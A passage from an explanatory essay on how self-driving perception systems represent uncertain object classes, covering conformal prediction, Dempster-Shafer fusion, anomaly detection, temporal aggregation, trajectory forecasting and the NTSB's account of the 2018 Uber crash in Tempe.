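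*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by computing a separate cut-off for each class from held-out objects of that class. Each class then has its own guarantee, and engineers can set a stricter target for pedestrians than for lorries. Timans and colleagues tested the method with existing object detectors on two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100k, and on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They reported results for six classes, including person, bicycle and car. The label sets met a 99% target on all three datasets, while the top label alone consistently fell short.

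The drawback was that the sets contained up to four classes on average. If a set includes "person", a planner that assumes the worst case will slow down for the object whatever the other classes are.

Even this guarantee applies only to a class as a whole. A 99% guarantee for one particular cyclist in one particular scene would require assumptions about the data. The class-level guarantee also covers only the objects the detector finds, so a pedestrian it misses gets no set.

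In segmentation, one must also decide which pixels the average includes. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2023) distinguishes sets that are valid at every pixel position from sets that are valid on average over the image. Validity at every position in principle requires a calibration for each position, and labelled images are scarce, so validity on average is much easier to achieve.

Mossina and colleagues tested the average kind on Cityscapes. When they allowed the sets to miss the true class at 5% of pixels, the ordinary labels already met the limit. Meeting a 1% limit required an average of 1.23 classes per pixel, and a 0.5% limit required 2.00. When they required the sets to be right at every pixel of an image, the sets included nearly all the classes at nearly every pixel.

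A 1% limit allows 1,728 missed pixels in a CamVid-sized image, so a prediction could miss all forty pixels of the distant child mentioned earlier and still meet it. Mossina and colleagues suggest restricting the guarantee to priority classes such as pedestrians and riders, which would suit driving better, but they did not test this.

When a model segments whole objects, their outlines can be as uncertain as their classes. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation*, Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2026) build sets of alternative outlines so that, in a chosen share of cases, at least one closely matches the real object. Unlike a list of classes, such a set can show that it is uncertain whether two neighbouring patches are one object or two. They tested the method on vehicles, farm fields and cells.

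### Refusing to label in Lisbon

Engineers can also use held-out data to decide when the software should give no class. A 2026 study of Lisbon street scenes, *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, did this pixel by pixel. The researchers filmed from bicycles in several districts. Software labelled the pixels as path, obstacle or background, and people checked a sample of the labels.

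One study added evidential outputs to three networks (DINOv2, Mask2Former and SegFormer). For each predicted class, it chose the loosest limits on data and model uncertainty that kept the error rate on held-out pixels within a target. In use, a pixel that exceeds either limit gets no class. The study repeated the procedure on COCO with four classes: person, car, bus and background.

With a target error rate of 1%, the results for four of the classes were:

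| Accepted pixels / errors among them | Lisbon path | Lisbon obstacle | COCO person | COCO car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 97.6% / 0.5% | 67.2% / 37.4% | 25.0% / 8.0% | 2.0% / 16.3% |
| Mask2Former | 93.4% / 1.3% | 93.3% / 65.0% | 30.2% / 7.2% | 3.1% / 15.2% |
| SegFormer | 99.2% / 98.0% | 89.1% / 0.6% | 22.1% / 9.2% | 1.5% / 18.8% |

The procedure missed its target badly for some classes even in Lisbon. The size of the miss is unclear because some of the figures don't fit the rest of the paper. For obstacles, the reported error is 65% after rejecting 7% of the pixels, but 73% of the pixels that Mask2Former labelled as obstacles were right before any rejection. If both figures describe the same pixels, rejecting 7% of them could leave at most 29% wrong.

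On COCO, the software rejected at least two thirds of the person pixels and at least about 97% of the car pixels, yet errors among the pixels it kept were still 7 to 19 times the target. The paper concludes that a change of data weakens both the filtering and the risk control, and recommends continuous monitoring and recalibration.

One would expect that conclusion when exchangeability fails, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The classes changed along with the images, and the limits for people and cars can't have come from the Lisbon pixels, which had neither class. The uncertainty estimates also changed in different directions. The gap in average entropy between wrong and right pixels shrank from 0.51 to 0.42 for DINOv2 but grew from 0.01 to 0.38 for Mask2Former.

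### Belief in a group of classes

Dempster-Shafer theory lets a system assign belief to a group of classes without dividing it among the members. Each group A gets a mass m(A) between 0 and 1, and the masses add up to 1.

For a blurred upright figure, the report could be m({pedestrian, cyclist}) = 1, which implies only that the figure is one or the other. The share of cyclists among such figures could be anything from none to all. An even split, with 0.5 on each class, would imply that half of them are cyclists, as might be true of a well-studied kind of blur.

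The difference matters when more evidence arrives. Dempster's rule combines two reports by multiplying the mass of each group in one by the mass of each group in the other and giving the product to the classes that the two groups share:

m(A) = 1/(1 − κ) · Σ_{B∩C=A} m₁(B) · m₂(C)

Here κ is the conflict, the total of the products for pairs of groups with no class in common. The rule throws these products away and scales up the rest. Suppose a second sensor puts 0.6 on cyclist and 0.4 on all classes together, the last part meaning "don't know":

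| First sensor's report | Conflict κ | Mass on cyclist | Mass on pedestrian | Mass on {pedestrian, cyclist} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All belief on the group | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Even split | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |

The rule treats half of the first report as evidence against a cyclist when the report uses the even split, but none of it when the report uses the group.

A planner that calculates expected costs still needs probabilities, and the usual conversion divides each group's mass equally among its members. The cyclist's probability is then 0.80 if the belief is divided after the second sensor reports, as with the group report, and 0.71 if it is divided before, as with the even split. Neither number is calibrated, because nothing in the theory ensures that 80% of objects given a cyclist probability of 0.80 are cyclists.

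Nineteen classes form more than half a million possible groups, so practical networks leave most of them out. Deregnaucourt, Laghmara and colleagues, in *A Conflict-Guided Evidential Multimodal Fusion for Semantic Segmentation*, use one network per sensor and allow only single classes and the group of all classes. Their networks can therefore express general ignorance but not "pedestrian or cyclist", the doubt that would help most here. (The evidential networks described earlier have the same limit.)

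The design copes well with broken sensors. Before combining the sensors' reports, it reduces the weight of any sensor that disagrees with the others at a given pixel. On a dataset of outdoor materials with the colour camera switched off, it reached a mean intersection over union of 41.7%, while CMNeXt, a leading rival, fell to 5.1%. With all the sensors working, CMNeXt scored higher, at 51.5% compared with 45.7%.

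### Falling back to a broader class

A class hierarchy also groups classes, but people choose the groups in advance. "Pedestrian" and "cyclist" might sit under "person or rider", and that class under "road user". The probability of a broad class is the sum of its members' probabilities, and the software reports the narrowest class whose probability reaches a required level. If that level is 0.85, an object with 0.48 for pedestrian, 0.40 for cyclist and 0.12 for sign is reported as "person or rider", with a probability of 0.88. The lidar model by Dreissig and colleagues, which falls back to "dynamic", uses this idea.

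The report gives a probability of 0.88 that this object belongs to one of the two classes, whereas a conformal set gives no probability for the individual object. It doesn't specify how the 0.88 divides between the classes, as an even split would by assigning 0.44 to each. Some decisions don't depend on the division. In the earlier table, braking hard has an expected penalty between 5.0 and 6.7, depending on the division, and slowing down has one between 7.3 and 9.0, so braking hard is always better. The missing division would matter more for forecasting.

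A hierarchy works poorly when the uncertainty is between classes on different branches. If the software can't tell whether an object is a pedestrian or a street sign, no sensible broad class contains both and excludes the rest. The software falls back to something like "object", and the planner loses the information that there were only two candidates, one of them a person. A prediction set or a Dempster-Shafer group avoids this problem because it can hold any combination of classes.

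### Objects that are on no list

All these reports use a fixed list of classes, but real streets also contain unlisted objects such as sofas, loose tyres and escaped cows. Softmax always divides 100% among the listed classes, so every percentage it assigns to a cow is wrong. Chan (2022) points out in *Detecting Anything Overlooked in Semantic Segmentation* that segmentation networks have no reject option and therefore fail on unknown objects by design.

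Networks can also assign a wrong class with high confidence when an object belongs to none of their classes. *Fishyscapes*, by Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, shows a street scene in which a network confidently labelled a dog as road. Softmax makes this easy because it depends only on the differences between class scores. If the dog's pixels score 1.0 for road and −5.0 for each of the other 18 Cityscapes classes, road gets a probability of 96%, even if real road normally scores far higher.

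When an object's class isn't on the list, neither recalibration nor a conformal set can give the right answer. The conformal guarantee assumes that new objects are like the held-out ones, which all had a class on the list. If the list has no class for dogs, the set for a dog on the road would most likely be {road}, and a planner that assumes the worst class in the set would still treat the dog as drivable road.

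### Scoring unfamiliarity

The usual remedy is an anomaly score, an extra number for each pixel that should be high where the image shows something the network was not trained to recognize. Blum and colleagues built Fishyscapes in 2019 to test such scores on networks trained for Cityscapes. One part, Static, consists of Cityscapes images with cut-out animals, furniture and other objects pasted in. Another, Lost & Found, consists of real photographs of small objects lying on the road. Blum and colleagues left out scenes in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, since both belong to known classes. They also kept most of the test images secret so that nobody could train a detector on them.

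They tried several scores. Some were computed directly from the softmax output, and one was the mutual information between dropout passes. Another was feature density, which measures how common the network's features for a patch were among the training images. They also trained a network with an explicit "unknown" class, using as examples the pixels that Cityscapes assigns to none of its usual classes.

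| Score | Lost & Found: average precision | Lost & Found: false alarms | Static: average precision | Static: false alarms | Cityscapes mean intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 1.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% | 39.8% | 80.3% |
| Softmax entropy | 2.9% | 44.8% | 15.4% | 39.8% | 80.3% |
| Mutual information (dropout) | 9.8% | 38.5% | 48.7% | 15.5% | 73.8% |
| Feature density | 4.3% | 47.2% | 62.1% | 17.4% | 80.3% |
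| "Unknown" class | 10.3% | 22.1% | 45.0% | 19.4% | 70.4% |

Average precision summarises the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous as the threshold varies. Random guessing would score 0.3% on Lost & Found and 2.5% on Static. The false alarm column gives the share of ordinary pixels that the software flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

Entropy did poorly, although in Mukhoti and Gal's experiment it found most of the errors between known classes. A model that confuses two known classes tends to spread out its probabilities, but it may not do so for an unknown object. The "unknown" class had the fewest false alarms on the real photographs but lowered segmentation quality by ten points. A model can learn this class only from the unknown objects that someone collected, and new ones may not resemble any of them.

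Detection has improved enormously since then. In September 2026, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, measured feature density for each known class with DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model. A second model, SAM3, then groups the pixels into segments, averages the scores within each one and clears the score wherever it recognises road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. Their results for a system trained on Cityscapes include:

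| Test | Average precision | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles on the road | 95.5% | 0.04% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies anywhere | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| Fishyscapes Static (validation images) | 99.6% | 0.004% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found (validation images) | 81.3% | 11.0% |
| ISSU, road anomalies (static subset) | 32.1% | 16.9% |

The near-perfect score on Static is weak evidence of performance on real roads. Methods trained with examples of unknown objects lead on Static, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this to the dataset's pasted images. The paper's own method, which uses no such examples, beat them in average precision on Lost & Found.

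Results on ISSU, a newer and larger benchmark, suggest that false alarms can rise sharply on streets unlike those in the training data. On the same subset, an older method called RbA had a false alarm rate of 3.9% when trained on ISSU's own images and 80.7% when trained on Cityscapes.

On Lost & Found, the grouping step raised SAFe's average precision from 60% to 81%, but it also raised the false alarm rate at 95% detection from 2.5% to 11%. SAM3 probably segmented a few small objects as part of the road, and clearing their scores made them very hard to detect.

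A planner needs separate objects more than pixels, but SAFe's results are weaker for objects. On OoDIS, a benchmark that scores each unknown object individually, SAFe beat the earlier methods, but its average precision was between 18% and 42%. It also takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 15 metres per second travels about 115 metres in that time. SAFe is currently too slow to warn a moving car, but it could help engineers search recorded drives for strange objects.

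### Planning around something unfamiliar

An anomaly score doesn't correspond to any class in a cost matrix, so before using the score, someone has to decide what an unfamiliar object might be and how serious it would be to hit it.

Suppose a team assumes that half of unfamiliar objects are as vulnerable as a pedestrian and half are as harmless to approach as a street sign. Based on the earlier table, the penalties for "unknown" are then 50 for keeping speed, 6 for slowing down and 8 for braking hard, so the car should slow down. If the object is either a sign or unknown, slowing down is better than keeping speed once the probability of "unknown" passes 4.3%. This threshold would be higher for a team that expected mostly plastic bags and lower for one that expected cows.

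Hammam recommends a similar response without the arithmetic. The car could slow down or keep a greater distance when an object's class is uncertain, and an unfamiliar object could trigger more conservative planning or a call for human supervision. These are reasonable defaults because they also give the sensors more time.

The 4.3% limit requires a probability, though, and an anomaly score isn't one. Engineers could calibrate the score on a collection of strange objects, but they would have no reason to expect the next strange object to resemble the ones they collected.

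Conformal prediction can limit how often a system flags familiar objects as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. If engineers compute anomaly scores for 99 familiar held-out objects and flag a new object only when it scores higher than all of them, they will flag at most 1% of familiar objects on average, as long as these are exchangeable with the held-out ones.

The false-alarm rate largely determines how much weight a planner should give a flag. In the Lost & Found test, about 0.3% of the pixels were anomalous. If a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 11% of normal pixels, only about one in 40 flagged pixels is anomalous. If it catches the same share but flags only 0.04% of normal pixels, about seven in eight are. A car could reasonably slow down for every flag from the second detector, but doing so with the first would mean slowing down almost all the time.

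The forecaster also needs an assumption about how an unknown object will move. A tyre and a dog in the road may get the same anomaly score, though only the dog will probably move. Measured speed is better evidence of future movement than the lack of a class, but an object that is standing still now may start moving. It is dangerous to treat "unknown" as "stationary", as Uber's software did with objects it labelled "other".

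## Following one object's class across pixels and time

A pedestrian crossing the road fills hundreds of pixels and stays in view for dozens of frames, so a segmentation network produces thousands of class distributions for one person, but a planner needs a single distribution. Some ways of combining them turn a weak guess into near certainty. The software can also lose earlier information about an object when its label changes, as Uber's software did before the fatal crash in Tempe.

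### From pixels to one object

The simplest way to get class probabilities for a whole object is to average those of its pixels. If forty pixels on a distant figure all have probabilities of 0.50 for pedestrian, 0.40 for cyclist and 0.10 for street sign, the figure gets the same three probabilities.

Multiplying the probabilities instead, which is correct for independent evidence, raises the odds of pedestrian against cyclist to (0.50 / 0.40)^40, or about 7,500 to 1. The software then reports a pedestrian with 99.99% certainty.

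Neighbouring pixels aren't independent. They share the same blur and the same shadow, and the network computes their scores from overlapping areas of the image, so if it is wrong about one it is probably wrong about the rest. A standard formula gives the number of independent measurements that n equally correlated ones are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation ρ of 0.9, forty pixels are worth about 1.1. More pixels barely help, since n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ.

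Averaging is the safer default, but it can make confident predictions look uncertain. If the network assigns a probability of 1.00 to "rider" on half of a Cityscapes cyclist's pixels and 1.00 to "bicycle" on the other half, the average is 0.50 for each class, the same as if it had assigned 0.50 to each class at every pixel. To avoid this, the software has to merge the two classes before it averages.

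Pixels along an object's outline are another problem because their uncertainty has little to do with what the object is. A figure measuring 4 by 10 pixels has 24 pixels on its outline and 16 inside. At twice the height and width, the outline's share falls from 60% to about a third.

Engineers who want a single uncertainty score for an image also have to choose how to combine the pixels' uncertainties, a step that *ValUES* (2024) notes is not needed when a network classifies whole images. Averaging over the whole image hides small objects. If forty pixels in a CamVid-sized image have an uncertainty of 0.90 and the rest have 0.05, the average is only 0.0002 higher than if every pixel had 0.05. *Better than Average* (2026) describes an alternative that slides a small window over the image and keeps the highest average. A 100-pixel window containing all forty pixels would score 0.39. The paper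 reports that taking location into account makes the score more useful.

### Predicting which segments are wrong

*Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Colling and colleagues, 2018) used measurements of whole segments to predict errors. It defined a segment as a connected patch of pixels with the same label, and counted a segment as false if it didn't overlap any real area of its class.

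For each segment they calculated its size, its average entropy and the average of a second measure:

D = 1 − p_first + p_second

D is 1 when the two most likely classes are tied and 0 when one class has all the probability. Measuring the segment's interior and outline separately gave fifteen numbers in all. A logistic regression used these numbers and the segment's average class distribution to estimate the chance that the segment was false.

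They tested this on Cityscapes with two versions of DeepLabv3+. The stronger one produced 45,194 segments, a quarter of them false:

| Method | AUROC | Segments judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assume every segment is real | 50.0% | 74.9% |
| Average entropy only | 77.9% | 76.3% |
| All measures | 87.7% | 81.9% |

The full method flagged about 60% of the false segments. Its accuracy implies that it also flagged roughly 3,700 real ones, about one in nine, so a car that deleted every flagged segment would delete some that show real people.

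How well a segment overlapped the real object correlated more strongly with D (−0.85), which is based on the gap between the two highest class probabilities, than with entropy (−0.70), which is based on the spread across all classes. This is a reason to keep at least the second-highest probability as well as the highest. Like other error warnings, though, the method doesn't indicate which class is right.

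Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues, in *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, extended the method to video, where segments can flicker on and off. They matched segments between frames by their overlap and added the measurements from up to ten earlier frames. A small neural network detected false segments better with a longer history, while gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, gained little. But the neural network predicted how well a segment overlapped the real object most accurately from a single frame. The test used only 142 hand-labelled frames.

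### Adding up the frames

To combine frames into one class distribution, engineers can use Bayes' rule:

P(c | z_1, …, z_t) ∝ P(c) · Π_i P(z_i | c)

P(c) is the probability of class c before the first frame, and the likelihood P(z_i | c) is the probability of the evidence in frame i if the object belongs to class c. Softmax instead gives the probability of the class given the image. Dividing the softmax output by the class's frequency in the training data makes it proportional to the likelihood. Without this division, a bias towards common classes enters the product again with every frame.

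Suppose the three classes start out equally probable and every frame has likelihoods of 0.5 for pedestrian, 0.4 for cyclist and 0.1 for street sign:

| Frames | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Street sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | almost 0 |
| 20 | 99% | 1% | almost 0 |

At ten frames a second, one second of weak evidence is enough to reach 90%.

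Multiplying an object's class probabilities across frames would be right if each frame were new evidence. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) does this to identify animals, and states the assumption that the observations are independent given the true class. It then keeps only the most likely class. Some overconfidence is harmless there, because the most likely class is the same whether ten frames count as ten observations or as two. But a planner that multiplies the probabilities by costs needs them to be accurate.

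Ten frames of a person half hidden by the same parked van are nearly the same frame repeated ten times. If they all contain the same error, the probability should stay at 50%. If the correlation between frames is 0.5, the ten frames are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones by the earlier formula, and the probability rises to about 58%.

False certainty is most dangerous when the true class is the less likely one. If an object has a likelihood of 0.8 for street sign and 0.2 for pedestrian in every frame, combining three frames lowers the probability of a pedestrian to 1.5%, which is below the 2.2% threshold for slowing down in the earlier example. If the three frames are nearly identical, the car no longer slows down after 0.3 seconds, even though the later frames added almost no new information.

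*Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) explains that a robot's views of an object are independent only when conditioned on both the object and its surroundings. The usual method leaves out the surroundings, so it misses the correlation they create between views. The paper approximates this correlation from the positions of the viewpoints.

A lidar system in *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020) uses a simpler remedy. It tracks objects that may be cars, pedestrians, cyclists or background, and counts a new frame as evidence only if the object's shape and number of lidar points have changed enough. The classifier runs only on those frames, which also saves computing time. Skipping similar frames wouldn't remove an error that persists from every angle, such as misclassifying a recumbent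 bicycle because the network was trained on few or none.

Engineers can also average class estimates over time. *Extended target tracking utilizing machine-learning software* (2023) gives each new estimate a weight K between 0 and 1, which limits the effect of one bad frame. If ten frames each give three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, their plain average has the same values, so repetition doesn't create false certainty. But averaging also doesn't increase certainty when the frames are independent.

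The paper lets K shrink as a track gets longer, on the grounds that an object seen for a long time is unlikely to change class. That is reasonable for most objects, but cyclists can get off their bicycles, and a tracker can confuse a person with the signpost they were standing behind. Suppose the estimated chance of a pedestrian is 10% in each of fifty frames and 90% in each of the next ten. A plain average over all sixty frames is only 23%, while a fixed K of 0.2 gives 81%.

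### When the label changes

Ivanovic and colleagues found that the most likely class changed at least once for 2.1% of tracked objects in the Lyft Level 5 data. Most of the changes were between "unknown" and a known class, but 14,500 objects switched from one known class to another, or about 13 per hour over the dataset's 1,118 hours.

Some of these objects were close. In one example, the software classified a car about 20 metres away, in the middle of an intersection, as a pedestrian. In another, it classified a pedestrian less than 10 metres away, who was waiting to cross, as a car.

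The 2.1% isn't an error rate, because a label change can correct an earlier mistake, and if an object is mislabeled throughout, its label never changes.

Ivanovic and colleagues tried to smooth out the changes by taking the most common label over five time steps, or half a second. This corrected only 1 to 3% of the cases. A majority vote over five steps can correct at most two wrong ones, so most of the wrong labels must have lasted longer than 0.2 seconds. A longer window would fix more of them but would delay the response to a real correction. With a two-second window, a new label takes about a second to become the most common, and a car at 15 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time.

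Multiplying the probabilities wouldn't have helped much either, because Lyft's distributions are almost one-hot. If a single frame gives the true class a probability of zero, the product stays at zero whatever the later frames show.

A wrong label can also disturb tracking. *CORT* (2024) describes a tracker for small onboard computers that matches objects class by class. In one example, the detector briefly labels a car as a bus, and the error affects tracking beyond the mislabeled frame, for a time that depends on the tracker's settings.

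### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was traveling at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did in the seconds before the crash.

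Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. The software gave an "other" object no goal, treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

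Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. In effect, the woman became a new object each time:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary, or along the left lane |
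| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would keep crossing. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around what it had classified as a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency.

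The software then began the one-second braking delay described earlier. When the second was over, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash. The software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

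It was already very late to brake when the much-discussed one-second delay began. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most Uber allowed, would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been about 35 miles per hour.

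The same calculation suggests that the car could have stopped within both limits until about 2.2 seconds before the impact. At that point the software had been detecting her for more than three seconds, but it classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It could also predict that a pedestrian intended to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe as well as to prevent one, and let braking build up four times as fast.

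Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. In this simulation, the software correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and began to brake more than four seconds before the impact, which prevented the crash.

The result is encouraging, but the new version contained other changes that the NTSB doesn't list, so the test doesn't show which change mattered. Uber also ran the test itself. Above all, the simulated software got the class right early, so the test doesn't show how it would have handled an object whose class remained in doubt.

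### Would class probabilities have prevented it?

The Tempe crash is the obvious example to cite when arguing that a car should keep several possible classes for an object. It shows the danger of discarding an object's recorded motion when its label changes. The woman's sideways movement was the best available clue to where she was going, and each new label removed that movement from the forecast.

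It is much weaker evidence for reporting class probabilities. Suppose perception had reported 0.4 for vehicle, 0.3 for bicycle and 0.3 for "other", and the forecaster had weighted its predictions to match. The forecaster would still have predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along the left lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was. None of these paths crosses in front of the car, so no weighting would have alerted the planner to a collision.

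Adding some probability for "pedestrian" might not have been enough either, because the software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict such a crossing from measured speed, but only if it kept detecting the object and labelling it a pedestrian. The NTSB published the labels but not the probabilities behind them, so nobody outside the investigation can check whether "pedestrian" had a meaningful probability.

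A better argument for probabilities is that they make this kind of reset less natural. If the chance of a bicycle rises from 40% to 45% and the chance of a vehicle falls from 45% to 40%, the top label changes, but such a small shift doesn't justify starting a new track. A forecaster that received the whole distribution would have no obvious point at which to discard the object's history. Still, Uber could fix the problem without probabilities by keeping the earlier positions whatever the label.

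A simpler system might also have prevented the death. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

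The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The finding did not concern software. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing mid-block.

### Evidence from the surroundings

An object's motion is also evidence about its class. The earlier pixel had probabilities of 0.48 for pedestrian, 0.40 for cyclist and 0.12 for street sign. If the object is moving at 5 metres per second, and 2% of pedestrians, half of cyclists and no signs move at about that speed, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a cyclist to 0.95. In Tempe, something crossing the lanes at walking pace was unlikely to be a car, so a longer memory of the object's motion might have improved the label as well as the forecast.

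Location is a riskier clue. Pedestrians are more common at crosswalks, so a system that used location would have lowered the probability of "pedestrian" in Tempe, where the victim was crossing away from a crosswalk and that probability was already too low.

The behaviour of other drivers can also reveal a mistake. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, wrote such inferences as logical rules and tested them in the CARLA driving simulator. If several cars cross an intersection from the side, the light ahead is probably red. If several cars change lanes at the same spot, away from any intersection, something is probably blocking the road. When the rules and the camera network disagreed, the system used the rules' conclusion.

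The rules raised accuracy on traffic lights in all eight recordings, for example from 48% to 85% in one with rain. The camera network alone was only 24 to 76% accurate, which left a lot of room for improvement. For stopped vehicles blocking the road, accuracy rose from between 23% and 93% to 100%. But every frame in that test contained an obstruction with a group of cars steering around it, so the test could not reveal false alarms.

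Kimbrell and colleagues did not try to separate pedestrians from cyclists. Their rules also depend on observing other traffic, so there may be no other road users to learn from on an empty road at night, as in Tempe.

Kimbrell and colleagues also tested a version that applied the rules only when the network was uncertain, which saves computing time. With noise added to the traffic-light images, this version raised the share of red lights found from 42–79% to 77–99%. It did less well with animals, which were absent from the network's training data. The network alone found none, and the combined system found them in about 30% of the frames where they appeared. Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the misses to the uncertainty estimate, which often failed to trigger the rules.

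## Predicting movement when the class is uncertain

A planner has to avoid where an object will be in two or three seconds, and an object's future position depends partly on its class. A forecaster that receives a probability for each possible class can include uncertainty about the class in its predictions of future positions. In the main experiment on this approach, however, the extra probabilities improved accuracy only slightly, and the improvement came from about 0.1% of the objects.

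### Why the class matters

An object's recent motion contains much of the information needed to predict where it will go. Something that has moved at a steady 5 metres per second will probably be about 10 metres further on in two seconds, whatever it is. The class helps most when the software has only just detected the object, or when the object is standing still. Speed alone can't distinguish a signpost from a person standing at the kerb who may step into the road.

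*Trajectory Prediction for Heterogeneous Agents* (De Almeida, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much knowing an agent's class helps predict its movement. It compares five kinds of forecaster with and without class labels on two sets of recordings, one of mixed outdoor traffic and one of people doing different jobs in a mock factory. The labels improved accuracy in most settings.

One of the methods tested stores the speeds and directions of past road users at each spot on a map. When a single map covered all classes, some spots showed a speed and direction between those of pedestrians and cyclists instead of a separate pattern for each. Using one map per class kept the patterns separate. The forecaster received a definite label for every object in these tests, so the results show the value of knowing the class but do not measure the value of knowing its probability.

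Forecast errors also grow faster for some classes than for others. In *SceneMiner* (2026), a system that starts its forecasts by assuming constant velocity, pedestrian error grew roughly in proportion to time, while vehicle error grew faster because vehicles follow curves at speed. A car doing 10 metres per second around a bend with a 50-metre radius is about 1 metre from its straight-line forecast after one second and about 9 metres after three.

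### Three ways to use an uncertain class

The usual design passes only the most likely label to the forecaster, so a wrong label can distort the forecast. Ivanovic and colleagues showed this with Trajectron++, a leading forecaster at the time. Its forecast for a car was sensible when the car was labeled "car", but spread out sharply when the car was mislabeled "pedestrian". This spread can make the self-driving car change its path suddenly to avoid places the other car will never go.

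Another design makes one forecast per class and weights each by the probability of the class:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p_c · p(y | x, c)

Here x is the object's motion so far, y is its future path and p_c is the probability of class c. The result is called a mixture. The third design feeds the motion and the whole class distribution into a single forecaster, which learns from recordings how objects with similar inputs moved next.

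Suppose the software has just detected an object and has no reliable speed for it yet. At typical speeds, the three classes lead to very different positions two seconds later:

| Class | Probability | Distance moved in 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.5 | 2.8 m |
| Cyclist | 0.3 | 10 m |
| Street sign | 0.2 | 0 m |

If only the top label, pedestrian, is used, the forecast is 2.8 metres and the planner receives no forecast for a cyclist. Averaging the three forecasts, weighted by class probability, gives 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.4 metres. This matches none of the three forecasts, as it is 1.6 metres beyond the pedestrian's and 5.6 metres short of the cyclist's.

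If the car will cross the object's line of travel at the 10-metre mark in two seconds, the mixture gives a 30% chance that a cyclist will be in the way. Based on the average position, 4.4 metres, the spot would be empty. Adding a margin of error doesn't help much. A bell curve with the same mean and spread as the three possibilities has a standard deviation of 3.8 metres. It gives only a 7% chance that the object will be within a metre of the 10-metre mark, and a 21% chance that it will be within a metre of the average, where there will be no object.

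Unlike averaging class probabilities over dropout passes, averaging predicted positions discards information a planner needs. Collision harm doesn't vary linearly with the object's position, so the planner has to use the separate positions and their weights to calculate the expected harm of a path.

The weights in a mixture must also be updated as new evidence arrives, including how the object moves. At the speeds assumed here, a cyclist travels 2.5 metres in half a second and a pedestrian only 0.7. If perception bases its class probabilities on appearance alone, the system must update them for the object's motion before using them as weights. A single forecaster that receives both the motion and the probabilities can learn to combine them, but it is not guaranteed to do so well.

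A forecast for every class also takes more computation. *MultiXNet* (Djuric, Cui and colleagues, 2020), a forecaster from Uber's self-driving unit, works directly from lidar data and handles several classes of road user. Ivanovic and colleagues point out that because it has separate outputs for each class, the software must either make a forecast for every class or pick one class. With 75 road users and 11 classes, forecasting every class would produce 825 forecasts, each possibly containing several paths.

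### How HAICU works

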